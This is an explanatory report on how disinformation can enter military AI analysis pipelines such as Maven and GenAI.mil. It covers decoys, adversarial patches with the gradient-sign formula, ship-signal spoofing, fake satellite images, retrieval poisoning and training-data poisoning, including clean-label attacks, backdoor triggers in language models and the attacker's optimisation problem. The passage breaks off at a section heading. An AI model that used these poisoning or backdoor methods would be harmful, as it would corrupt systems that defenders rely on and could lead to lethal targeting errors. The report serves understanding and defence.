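# Disinformation Aimed at Military AI Analysis and How Its Errors Grow

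## How military AI turns data into assessments, and where false data can enter

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort more data than their analysts could review. Software labels objects in satellite images, searches documents, drafts summaries and suggests targets, while people approve or correct some of its output. An adversary who knows this has a reason to feed the software false data. In this setting, disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to mislead a machine, whether or not it also reaches people. The fear is that a small falsehood will become a high-confidence assessment, copied into many documents, and that a commander will act on it.

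The evidence for that fear is uneven. Researchers have made some of these attacks work in experiments. Militaries have also made serious errors with AI when no adversary was known to be involved. In 2026, for example, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a flawed report that an analyst had prepared with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relayed CNN's reporting. Other scenarios are still hypothetical.

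### From collection to decision

The analysis pipeline is the series of partly automated steps that turn collected data into an intelligence assessment or a decision. Much of its software consists of decision support systems, programs that process data and offer assessments or options to a human who decides. These systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Engineers built the early ones around decision trees and added expert knowledge by hand. Developers now train them on large volumes of data instead, so the quality of their output depends on material that no single person has read.

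More is publicly known about the American Maven Smart System than about any other system of this kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir. The US military uses it in all its combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field of warfare, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

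Analysis starts with data collected by satellites, drones, radars and acoustic detectors, along with intercepted calls and radio traffic and reports from human sources. Open sources add news, social media posts and the position signals that ships broadcast. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count of 179 distinct data sources for the Maven deployment at US Central Command in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Checking is uneven from the start, because a service that runs its own radar knows how it behaves and can test it, but has no such knowledge of a stranger's social media post.

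The next step is ingestion, which brings all this data into one system in compatible formats. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. During or after ingestion, computer-vision models search the images for objects of interest and label each one. On a Maven screen, a yellow box marks a possible target, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

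Human analysts are still responsible for validating the labels, a process CSIS describes as quick. The satellite firm Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that volume, analysts can check what the model flags, including false alarms, but they will rarely check the rest for objects it missed.

The models that do the labelling are trained earlier, and often somewhere else. A computer-vision model learns from examples, which in Maven's case are millions of images that have already been labelled. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, oversaw the production of these models until a reorganisation in 2026. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from a much broader range of web text, books and computer code, chosen by the companies that build them. An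 armed force that buys such a model can test how it behaves but is unlikely to be able to inspect the material it was trained on.

A language model's training stops at some date, so on its own the model contains nothing about later events, and it also lacks a unit's own files. Retrieval supplies this missing information. When a user asks a question, the software searches a collection of documents or the web, picks the passages that match best, and adds them to the question. The model then writes its answer from both. One of Maven's tools does something similar with documents that users upload. GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon gives its staff commercial chatbots, launched with retrieval and with answers "web-grounded against Google Search", according to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025).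 The office presented this as a safeguard against invented answers. It ties an answer to existing documents, but users still have to check whether those documents are true, and they may not open them.

Data fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. For example, it can match a radar contact, a photograph and a broadcast position to the same ship at one place. Fusion can correct errors, because sensors with different weaknesses seldom fail in the same way at the same time, but it can also spread errors. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that some platforms may flood the data stream with reports from a single sensor in one area, leading both people and computers to give that source too much weight. Maven shows the fused picture on a single map, where analysts can compare data from different sensors if they have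 time.

Analysts or language models then turn this picture into a written report. Vendors advertise language models that draft briefings and explanations, and Maven has a feature that automatically sends releasable products to the networks of partner countries. Traditionally, an analyst writes the report and a colleague or superior reviews it, but this is no longer always the case. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin to transmit "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to commanders, and that "no human hands" would take part in that product, according to a news article reposted on SoylentNews. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, intelligence experts told CNN that US agencies use different tools under different safety standards and share no single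 standard for verifying the output.

The last step is the decision to strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. The commander is meant to catch errors at this step but has little time to do so. Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which is one every 3.6 seconds. Another official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the 2026 war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day.

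Sources disagree about how this pace affects accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures cover only speed and staffing, and its account relies partly on Palantir's own documents. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The system's accuracy matters here because an attacker's false data adds to whatever errors the system already makes.

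### Other systems in use

GenAI.mil has far more users than Maven, and they use it for more routine work. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million unique users among the department's more than 3 million personnel, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Google's Gemini was the first chatbot on the platform, and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok joined it that month. All three are cleared at Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). This clearance covers who may see what users type in, but not whether the information a chatbot finds on the web is true.

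Maven's own language model runs on classified networks. Until 2026 it was Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's actions against the company were illegal. CSIS could not say which company's model, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that "we just need to be careful" about the way the system is "pouring data in and pulling data out".

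The public learned of Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems through investigative journalism. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that the Israeli military treated this kind of software as an aid under extensive oversight before October 2023, and that the policy changed afterwards. One source told the journalists, "We didn't go through them one by one". If that account is right, a change in policy can remove a human check from a pipeline without any change to the software.

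China's systems are harder to judge. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that three Georgetown University researchers read thousands of procurement requests published by the Chinese military over three years, and found projects for ship tracking, target acquisition, decision support and software that follows foreign news. Such requests show what an army wants to try, but are much weaker evidence of what its units have. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, describes an AI agent for analysing satellite images that, according to the Chinese researchers who announced it, overcomes obstacles without human intervention. However, analysts interviewed for Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) called Beijing's official posture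 cautious and noted that its forces lack the operational data that American forces have gathered over decades.

The public record on Russia is even thinner. According to the text on SoylentNews, a CSIS analysis describes data from Russian drone operations in Ukraine feeding two AI platforms, Platform-GNS and Avtomat. *The Data Is the Target* (Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, 2026) lists Russia among the countries adopting sophisticated decision support systems. It adds that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

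### Why secret and open data end up together

Several pressures discourage designers from limiting such systems to the military's own data, as a cautious designer might. The most obvious is that these systems generally become more effective as they take in more data. The longer extract of Bresnick and Probasco's article in Homeland Security Newswire gives this as the reason for combining military and intelligence sources with commercial and open ones. An enemy also hides its most valuable equipment, so direct observations are scarce and analysts will want whatever other data exists.

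Open data can also be valuable. During the war with Iran, Chinese firms, some with military links, combined AI with open-source data and sold the results as intelligence on US force movements, according to the Daily Herald's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*. It is unclear whether the intelligence was as good as the firms claimed. Palantir's MetaConstellation, another platform that Wood and colleagues describe, takes in satellite and radar data, ship transponder signals and social media posts. One set of models then processes the text, while another tracks objects in the images.

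Open data also gets in without any decision by an analyst. A language model on a classified network learned its language and most of its general knowledge from public text before it was installed there. Isolating the network keeps secrets in but does not remove what the model has already learned.

### Four places where false data can enter

An attacker can start by altering the observed scene, meaning the sights or sounds a sensor records. The change may be meant to fool any observer, as with a dummy tank, or to fool the software in particular. Evasion means shaping an input so that it causes an error in an already trained model, for instance by painting a pattern on a vehicle so that the model labels it as something else. The model doesn't change, so removing the pattern removes the error. The attacker must get the altered object or signal in front of the right sensor at the right time.

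A slower method is data poisoning, which means deliberately altering or adding to a model's training data so that the trained model makes errors. The attacker has to act before training, perhaps years before the model is used in a war, and usually cannot know whether the planted data ended up in the final training set. If the poisoning works, its effect is present in every installed copy of the model. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model passes ordinary tests. The Israeli research institute INSS points out that this lets an adversary prepare an attack long before a crisis and leave the defender unsure whether a model has been tampered with.

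False data can enter a third way, through the documents a system retrieves. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false documents where the system will look them up when it answers, and leaves the model unchanged. A false web page can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it, and an uploaded file as soon as someone adds it to the collection. This is easier to fix than a poisoned model because deleting the document removes the cause, provided that someone finds it and no one has already copied its claims elsewhere. INSS uses "data poisoning" for tampering with either training sets or the stores of knowledge from which systems retrieve. The distinction matters because a model that passed every test before delivery can still give a false answer based on a page published after delivery.

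Finally, false data can enter through stored records, which include target lists, unit reports, ship registers and earlier assessments. An intruder or a disloyal insider could alter them. They can also go wrong without an enemy, because the pipeline writes to the same stores it later reads, so a mistaken assessment becomes background information for later ones. China's military press has often written about the danger of distorted or falsified data, and Lim (2026) connects that danger to the country's political purges in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Officers who fear punishment may overstate the readiness of their units. According to UNIAN's summary of Lim's argument in *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, AI would then make the false figures look like a machine-checked assessment. A defence that looks only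 for foreign tampering would miss these overstated reports.

Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, matters at all four points. However, it cannot expose a decoy, because a photograph of a wooden tank can come from a genuine camera and have the correct time and place recorded.

### How this differs from propaganda and from hacking

Ordinary disinformation works only if enough people see a false story and believe it. A document aimed at a retrieval system can sit on a page that no human ever visits. INSS stresses that the user may never see the original manipulation, only its effects in a summary, classification or search result from a system the user trusts. The search software has to select the planted text and the model has to use it, but the text does not have to be persuasive.

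Analysts and AI models draw on many of the same public sources, including Wikipedia, so an analyst who checks a doubtful answer from a model may find the same false claim and take it as confirmation.

Hacking usually requires access to a protected system. An attacker who parks a decoy in a field or edits a public web page does not need that access, because the target collects the false data itself through routine satellite passes and web searches. Changing a stored record, such as an entry in a classified database, generally does require a break-in or an insider, but an attacker may get the same result by planting false data upstream and waiting for the pipeline to record it.

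INSS concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Its four examples support this for civilian systems, but none involves a military pipeline. They are a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated in 2016, tampering with Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

### What it means for an error to grow

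Any large system contains errors, and most of them have no further effect. Error amplification is an increase, as an error moves along the pipeline, in the confidence placed in it, the number of products it reaches, or the harm done by acting on it. Each of these can increase without the others. Suppose that an adversary posts a false shipping notice saying that a certain warehouse stores missile parts.

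Readers can become more confident in a claim when its qualifiers are lost as it is passed on. A chatbot retrieves the notice and writes that the warehouse "reportedly" holds missile parts. The analyst's summary leaves out "reportedly", so the next reader sees a plain statement, although there is no new evidence about the warehouse. Probasco and colleagues give another example of the effect of wording. A system might report a 90 percent chance of an uprising, or it might report that unrest followed in 90 percent of the past cases in which certain indicators appeared. The figure is the same, but only the second version lets the reader ask whether the past cases resemble this one. Asking another chatbot may not correct the error. A page of the Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, presents the three chatbots on GenAI.mil as a chance to get "a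 first, second and third opinion", but if all three find the same shipping notice, their agreement adds no independent evidence.

Reach is the number of places where a claim ends up. The claim about the warehouse may stay in one analyst's notes, or it may spread to a shared database, a daily briefing and an ally's target file. Consolidating systems makes it easier for the claim to spread. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Using separate systems was slow and wasteful, but a false entry in one did not automatically appear in the others. A correction could spread through Maven as quickly as an error, if someone issued it and every copy still linked to the original.

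The consequences of a false claim depend on what people do with it. If an analyst files it, it wastes a little storage. If a planner sends a drone to look, it uses up a flight, though the flight may expose the falsehood. If a commander orders a strike, people may die in a warehouse full of furniture. An error can grow in one of these respects without growing in the others. For example, thousands of users may see a doubtful label that nobody acts on, and aircraft can be launched because of a single report that was never shared.

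## Decoys, spoofed signals and synthetic images

When an attacker alters the observed scene, the software may work as its designers intended and still produce a false result. A camera can take a sharp picture of a dummy gun, and a radio receiver can correctly log a ship's broadcast that gives the wrong position. An AI-generated image may show a scene that never existed, and a collection program saves it along with thousands of genuine images.

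### A decoy in front of an image classifier

If an army places an inflatable howitzer in a field and a drone flies over it, the drone's camera records the object's outline, colour and shadow but not that it is full of air. A recognition model might then draw a box around the object and label it "artillery" with a score of 0.94. The score only reflects how well the object fits what the model learned about artillery, but an analyst may read it as a 94 percent chance that there is a gun in the field. If the model's developers never showed it any dummies, a good dummy may score as high as a real gun.

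Data fusion can correct this mistake if data from another sensor contradicts it. A rubber gun has no warm engine and may give a weak radar echo, so decoy makers try to supply the missing signals. One Chinese company advertises inflatable, full-scale radar vehicles with moving parts, and another sells radar reflectors and devices that simulate a vehicle's signature, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). If the camera, infrared sensor and radar all pick up matching false signals, fusion will raise confidence that the gun is real. The sales material does not show that these products can produce such a match.

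Defense One also describes a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue force fired on what it took to be the Red force's artillery. The Red commander had spread decoy guns and false signatures of units and troops over the range. He said afterwards that these had tricked Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting into shooting at false targets. Blue gave away its positions by firing and lost more than half of its fire units. But the account comes from the winning commander in a peacetime exercise, and it doesn't make clear how much the AI contributed to the error.

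### Evasion outside the laboratory

A decoy like this can fool people too. Many evasion attacks are aimed at the software alone, and the attacker calculates them. Since a neural network turns pixel values into scores by arithmetic, an attacker with a copy of the network can work out how a small change to each pixel would affect its error. A simple version, the fast gradient sign method, produces the altered image as follows:

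x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L measures the model's error, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to increase that error. The attack moves every pixel in that direction by a small amount, ε. The image may look the same to a person even though the model's answer changes.

Thousands of academic papers deal with attacks of this kind. Around 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an enemy could use such attacks in military operations. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they imagined an enemy hiding a valuable asset from American cameras, imaging radar and radio interception.

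The researchers first tested the attack on a computer, using a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. Their model classified 73 percent of the clean pictures correctly. When the attacker had an exact copy of the model, accuracy fell to 8 percent. When the attacker knew neither the model's design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute model to calculate the attack, accuracy still fell to 18 percent. Keeping the model secret therefore gave the defender little protection, at least with this simple model.

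These attacks changed every pixel in the digital file. An enemy would have to break into the network to do that to a military sensor feed, and could do more destructive things once inside. The researchers assumed that an enemy outside the network would instead use an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern designed to make a model misread camera images that contain it.

Zhang and colleagues tested patches by driving a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They generously assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the three detection models. Patches added digitally to test images cut detection almost to zero, but printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet, a printed patch could make the models detect one Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.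 At the distances where military aircraft operate, the researchers estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field, too large for a moving vehicle.

Video makes hiding harder still. Even if a patch hid a vehicle in 99 percent of frames, a model processing 30 frames a second would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for other software to track it. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but successive frames show nearly the same view, so the identifications could cluster, with longer gaps between them.

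In a simulated radar test, researchers added the bright reflection of a foot-wide metal reflector to vehicles in radar images, and an AI model's score for finding and naming the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56. Reflectors also draw attention to the place the enemy wants to hide.

In the audio tests, crude methods reduced accuracy more than the calculated attack did. A program that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82 percent of the time on clean recordings. The calculated attack lowered this to 70 percent, added static to 56 percent, and a reduced sampling rate to 32 percent. The researchers could also make transcription software turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward" with no audible change to the recording, but this failed when they sent the recording by radio.

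Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. A patch that confuses a camera will not fool a radar, and an enemy usually has cheaper ways to hide. Their conclusion is a useful check on laboratory claims, but it covers only missed detections. The researchers left decoys, which create false detections, for later work.

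The study is also several years old, and a newer model or patch would need its own test. It already described attacks on speaker recognition as improving quickly. One method it cited needed no inside knowledge of the model and succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of over-the-air trials, though typically in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. The Zhurihe exercise, reported in 2025, doesn't overturn RAND's finding, because it concerns ordinary decoys, which RAND had set aside and which require no knowledge of the enemy's model.

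### False positions at sea

Most large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Receivers on the coast and satellites pick up the messages, and tracking software joins those with the same identity number into a path on a map. Other software uses these paths to detect events, such as a port call or a passage through a strait. Aircraft use a similar system, but the cases below all concern ships.

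There are two common ways to falsify these tracks. In satellite-navigation spoofing, someone outside the ship transmits signals that imitate those of navigation satellites, and the ship's receiver calculates a wrong position. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* explains that the ship's AIS beacon takes its position from the same receiver, so it broadcasts the error to everyone nearby. In AIS spoofing, the sender deliberately transmits false information, such as a false name or position. Ships do this to evade sanctions or hide cargo transfers, according to the tracking platform MarineTraffic, cited in an Arabic-language report by Al Jazeera. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals instead of imitating them.

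If a ship broadcasts a false position, comparing the broadcast with radar or satellite images should reveal no ship at that position and, somewhere else, a ship with no matching broadcast. But the second clue helps little where many crews have switched off their beacons, because one more ship without a broadcast would hardly stand out. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026) reports that the tracking company Windward counted 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas on 21 April 2026, of which only 74 were broadcasting.

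A false identity on a real ship is harder to catch. Fortune describes tankers that broadcast the identity numbers of ships scrapped years ago. A satellite image of the reported position will show a tanker, so a system that checks only for a ship of the right type will treat the false identity as confirmed. To expose it, someone has to compare the hull with old photographs or find the scrapping record.

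GPS interference in the Gulf has been heavy since 2025. During the fighting in June that year, Windward counted an average of 972 affected ships a day. In the 2026 war with Iran, it counted more than 1,650 on 7 March, according to its report *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*. Windward sells tracking services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but other reports also describe large disruption. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that jamming was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026.

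Much of this data is easy to recognise as false. In May 2026, tracking maps showed about 120 ships in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots while making no progress. An analyst quoted in Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* thought Gulf states had probably switched on electronic defences against Iranian missiles and drones, and that shipping was "caught in the crossfire". If so, the false positions were not disinformation, because nobody meant to mislead the people or software tracking the ships.

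*Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes a more plausible pattern that appeared in March off the coast of the United Arab Emirates. Vessels seemed to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, but they weren't following those tracks. A program that counts passages through the strait could have recorded traffic that never took place. Al Jazeera reported that the data firm Kpler tightened its monitoring to keep false transits and port calls out of its trade figures.

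In November a fake Iranian supertanker called "Khat Shekan" appeared on tracking sites, apparently sailing past the American naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) noted that the tanker had no track record, which is odd for a ship of that size. The monitoring service TankerTrackers declared the signal spoofed within hours, and satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). President Trump was threatening at about that time to sink any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade, so a false track could have had serious consequences.

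None of these signals is publicly known to have fooled a military system, though a navy that had pursued a false signal would have little reason to announce it. The reports describe trouble for crews, tracking companies and market analysts. Navies also have their own radars and patrol aircraft. Windward's *Iran War Exposes AIS Gaps and the Need for Multi-Source Intelligence* shows how much such sources can add: on 15 April, radar satellites found 19 vessels longer than 250 metres in the Hormuz region, whatever their beacons were broadcasting.

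### Synthetic images in an open-source collection

A fabricated satellite image usually reaches an analyst through a social media post. The collection software stores the picture with its caption, the account name and the time of posting. An image model might label the picture "damaged building", while a language model extracts a place and an event from the caption. Together they produce a structured entry such as "radar destroyed, US base, Qatar". Fusion software then searches for other reports of an attack at that place and time. In a database, this entry looks much like one from a real satellite pass, unless the software keeps a link to the post.

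In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. The "before" picture was a Google Earth image of a different American base, in Bahrain, taken in February 2025. The "after" picture was an AI-altered copy, with cars parked in exactly the same places, according to Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reported that Google's detection tool also found an invisible watermark that the company's AI software leaves in images.

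This fake would have been hard for a fusion system to reject because much of the story around it was true. AAP cites a report that two ballistic missiles had hit Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar. Iran had also attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). A system could have confirmed an Iranian strike at either base from these other reports, but they did not support the claim that a radar had been destroyed. Software that records the strike and the radar's destruction as one event can treat both as equally credible.

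Another AI-generated image circulated as evidence that American and Israeli aircraft had bombed the painted outline of a plane on an Iranian airfield. The coordinates printed on it were gibberish, and Iran had not confirmed using such decoys, according to Fact Crescendo Sri Lanka's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images*. An analyst who believed the image might have marked a successful strike as a failure, and planners could then have sent aircraft back to bomb a target already destroyed.

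Some fakes also use a trusted name. An account on X posed as MizarVision, a real Chinese satellite-intelligence firm that publishes only on Chinese platforms, and posted pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. DW found that the plumes of smoke were near copies of one another, pasted over a real layout of storage tanks. Collection software that ranks sources by name would have rated the fake account too highly. Meanwhile, commercial satellite companies had restricted public access to their sharpest images to prevent their use in targeting, which left fewer genuine pictures to compare with the fakes.

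Satellite imagery can often reveal whether a picture is fake. After a militant attack on Niamey airport in Niger, pictures circulated that seemed to show the passenger terminal on fire, and the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to show they were fake. Major militaries can make the same comparison when they have a recent image of the site. Public reports about the Iran war show that fakes reached large audiences, in one case getting millions of views, but they do not show that any military system accepted one as real.

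Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, argues that masses of AI-generated images could help an armed force deceive, surprise or confuse an opponent, and could influence the pace of combat in the information environment. Propagandists used to stage photographs or reuse old ones, but image generators let them produce large numbers of pictures from written descriptions.

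The technology behind this argument exists, and Meier also draws on past operations. In the 1980s, a Soviet story that the US Army had created AIDS moved from an Indian newspaper through other countries' press to an American television broadcast, a route that made its origin harder to see. In 2014, the Islamic State spread images of its convoys under a single hashtag as it advanced on Mosul. But these operations targeted people, and Meier presents the effect on the morale of Mosul's defenders as a hypothesis. His report is an overview of selected literature and does not demonstrate that massed synthetic images can mislead a military pipeline. Meier also describes synthetic images as having the advantage of not needing old source material, but the Iran fakes made little use of it. Several were built on existing satellite pictures, which helped fact-checkers identify them.

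Several fakes that agree with one another would be harder to dismiss than one. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* describes a scenario in which an AI system confirms a ceasefire violation because sensor data, video and other evidence all point to it, although the evidence may be fake. The article in The Decoder on China's military raises a related fear, that armed forces will flood social media with false signals to deceive an enemy's AI, and that this will set off an escalation neither side wanted. Both scenarios are hypothetical.

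### How officers argue for deceiving machines

Military writers have begun to turn these possibilities into doctrine. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, both US Army officers, argue in Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* that armies can no longer count on hiding from so many sensors and should instead influence how the enemy's commanders and AI systems interpret what they see.

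One way to deceive an opponent is to show it data that is accurate but misleading. At Cannae in 216 BCE, Hannibal put his weaker troops in the centre of his line. The Romans correctly saw this weakness and attacked it, and his stronger troops closed in from both sides. A modern recognition model could likewise label every vehicle in a formation correctly while the software that predicts the enemy's plan gets it wrong. Tests for fake images would not help, because the images would be real.

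Askew and Salinas also recommend using what the enemy already expects. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, German planners thought the Allies would probably land near Calais. The Allies encouraged this belief with false radio traffic, dummy equipment, double agents and an invented army under General Patton. When the real invasion came, German commanders kept their reserves near Calais. In a machine, such expectations come from its training data and its designers' assumptions.

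Jacob Simpson gave a more technical example in 2020 in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. An enemy's warning system might treat a sudden rise in transport flights as a sign of an attack. If Australia knew what level triggers the alarm, it could prepare while keeping its flights below that level. The enemy would see and correctly count every flight but receive no warning. Simpson added that no real data exists for future wars, so developers have to simulate much of it, and the simulations will contain the developers' beliefs about the enemy. His plan's weakness is that Australia would first have to learn what the system measures and what level triggers it.

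Overloading an AI system requires less knowledge of this kind. Askew and Salinas suggest overwhelming AI with false signals or giving it situations unlike those in its training data. An American general is working on electronic decoys meant to "raise the noise floor" around friendly forces, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Chinese military writers describe a broader programme, which Defense One calls "counter-AI warfare". It combines false data with attacks on algorithms and computing power, including floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up the enemy's processors. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that false detections also overload human reviewers, who eventually have to ignore the AI. However, the defender can use each decoy it discovers to retrain the model.

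Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that AI might help those who hide more than those who search. An army has complete data about its own forces and could use it to design convincing false signatures, while its enemy has to work from incomplete and possibly false observations. They also expected that deceivers could exploit the approximations in data fusion software. But they acknowledged that deception takes resources from other operations and is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

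Cannae and Normandy support the general idea that people misread what they see, but neither case involved software. Practice also seems to lag behind theory. *Like Moths to a False Flame*, a U.S. Army article, says that Army units already have ways to counter the enemy's faster targeting, but describes them as "unexercised".

The methods also conflict. Simpson mainly wants to make the enemy lose trust in its own surveillance system, and he thinks a single successful deception might do this permanently. The Normandy plan, by contrast, needed the Germans to keep trusting their intelligence for as long as the Allies wanted German reserves held at Calais. An army that floods a system with obvious false alarms may lead its operators to switch it off, after which the army can no longer use it to deceive them.

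## Poisoning the data that models learn from

Data poisoning changes the model itself, so its effects can last much longer than those of a decoy, which works only while a sensor is pointed at it.

### How false examples change a model

A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software gives the network an example, compares its output with the answer supplied with that example, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the difference. Training works the same way on a false example as on a true one, because the software checks the output only against the supplied answer.

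The crudest way to exploit this is to supply wrong labels. If an attacker labels pictures of rocket launchers "civilian truck", each picture moves the model's parameters towards giving launchers that label. Ordinary tests will reveal random wrong labels because they lower accuracy everywhere, but wrong labels on one type of vehicle barely change the overall score and may still hide that vehicle in later images. The attacker needs some access to the labelling. The INSS report *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) points to crowdsourcing platforms, where large pools of outside workers label data, as one way to get it. Someone comparing the pictures with their labels can catch this kind of poisoning.

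A clean-label attack passes that inspection because every label is correct. The attacker takes a picture of an ordinary truck and changes its pixels slightly. A person still sees a truck, but the network's internal values for the picture now resemble those for a launcher. Because the picture is labeled "truck", training shifts the boundary between the two categories to put such values on the truck side, and the network may then classify a real launcher as a truck. This attack is harder than changing labels because the attacker needs a good estimate of how the network represents images.

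An attacker plants a backdoor by pairing a trigger with the wanted output in the training data. In one of Hershkovitz's hypothetical cases, a model for satellite images labels any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly. It labels all other ships correctly, and the backdoor stays dormant until the symbol appears, perhaps years later. Like RAND's printed patches, a painted trigger may be too small for a distant camera to resolve. A trigger in text, such as a rare phrase, doesn't have this problem.

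Checking examples one at a time can miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor by itself, yet plant one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples could link the bad behaviour either to the trigger or to the task as a whole, and clean examples without the trigger rule out the second. Adding clean data is therefore not a reliable defence against poisoned data.

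### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

An attacker looking for the best possible poison has to predict the result of somebody else's training. Researchers express this as one optimisation inside another:

choose P, with |P| ≤ k, to minimise A(θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and D ∪ P is the two combined. The limit k is the maximum number of examples the attacker can get into the training set. θ stands for the model's parameters, and L measures the model's total error on the training data. The second line describes ordinary training by a developer who doesn't know that P is there, and θ* is the finished model.

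A measures how far the finished model is from making the error the attacker wants, so a successful attack has a low A. For a backdoor, A has two parts. One rises if the trigger fails to produce the output the attacker wants. The other rises if the model makes errors without the trigger, because those errors would reveal the attack.

Solving this nested problem exactly would take a complete training run for each candidate P, because every change to P changes θ*. The attacker also rarely knows D. The attacker can instead train a smaller substitute model on similar data and hope that the result carries over, as it did in RAND's evasion tests. In experiments on large language models, researchers often skip the search, write documents that display the wanted behaviour, and count how many are needed to plant it. That count corresponds to k, and earlier studies of language models assumed that it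 had to grow in proportion to the size of D.

### What the 250-document study planted

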